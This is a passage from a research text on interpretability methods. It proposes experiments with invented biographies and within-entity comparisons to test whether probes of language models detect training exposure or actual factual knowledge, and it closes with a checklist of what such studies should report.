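Training a model on invented people would let researchers choose exposure and knowledge separately. Gottesman and colleagues list several earlier experiments that used artificial biographies or inserted made-up facts into training text, though to study how models learn rather than to test familiarity probes. A suitable experiment for probes would assign names at random to four groups:

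| | Text teaches 2 facts | Text teaches 10 facts |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 mentions | Group A | Group B |
| 10,000 mentions | Group C | Group D |

The researchers would train the probe only on groups A and D, where exposure and knowledge rise together as they usually do in real text, and then test it on groups B and C. A probe that detects exposure would score C higher, and one that detects knowledge would score B higher. Randomly assigning names to groups would prevent systematic differences in how the names look.

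This design separates exposure from knowledge, which fine-tuning on Wikipedia pages does not. However, it requires checking that the model learned the intended facts, since 1,000 mentions spread over ten facts may not be enough. The result might also depend on the kind of filler text used for the extra mentions in group C. And a small model trained on artificial biographies may represent people differently from a large model trained on the web, so the experiment would be better evidence of what probes can detect than of what existing probes do detect.

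### Several facts about one entity

Comparing questions about a single entity holds its popularity, exposure and name constant without having to measure them. Suppose a model correctly answers questions about a novelist's birthplace and profession but not about her employer or spouse. An entity-level score is the same for all four questions, so it ties every right answer with every wrong one, and its AUROC is exactly 0.5.

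Vicuna 13B averaged 45% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.3 between entities. After subtracting the variation expected by chance, differences between entities account for roughly a quarter of the variance in single answers, so even a perfect entity-level score could explain no more than that.

To predict which facts a model knows, a probe must read an activation that depends on the question as well as the name. Such a probe could still succeed by learning that birthplaces are easier than employers. We can remove this advantage with two entities and two relations. Suppose the model knows the birthplace but not the employer of novelist A, and the employer but not the birthplace of novelist B. The quantity to test is

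(score for A's birthplace − score for A's employer) − (score for B's birthplace − score for B's employer)

Anything that raises all of A's scores or the scores for all birthplaces cancels out. If the result is positive on average over many such sets, the probe contains information about particular facts. The co-occurrence count of each fact could still explain a positive result, so a study with an open corpus should control for that too.

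### What to report

A study that claims a familiarity probe measures more than popularity should report at least the following:

- How the researchers chose the entities, how many they discarded and why, and the main result with the discarded entities included.
- The numbers of right answers, wrong answers and refusals, with refusals kept separate from the other two.
- The source, language edition and dates of the page views, and whether the analysis used raw values, logarithms or ranks.
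- Mention counts in the training text if the corpus is public, and their correlation with page views for the entities in the study.
- The correlation between the probe score and each popularity measure.
- The AUROC of popularity alone, the probe alone and both together on the same held-out entities, with confidence intervals that resample whole entities.
- The other variables in the baseline, including entity type and relation, and whether it allows for curved relationships.
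- Results within popularity bands, with the number of right and wrong answers in each band.
- The correlation between page views and exposure at which exposure alone could explain the result.
- The score of a classifier that sees only the text of the name, tested on the same entities.
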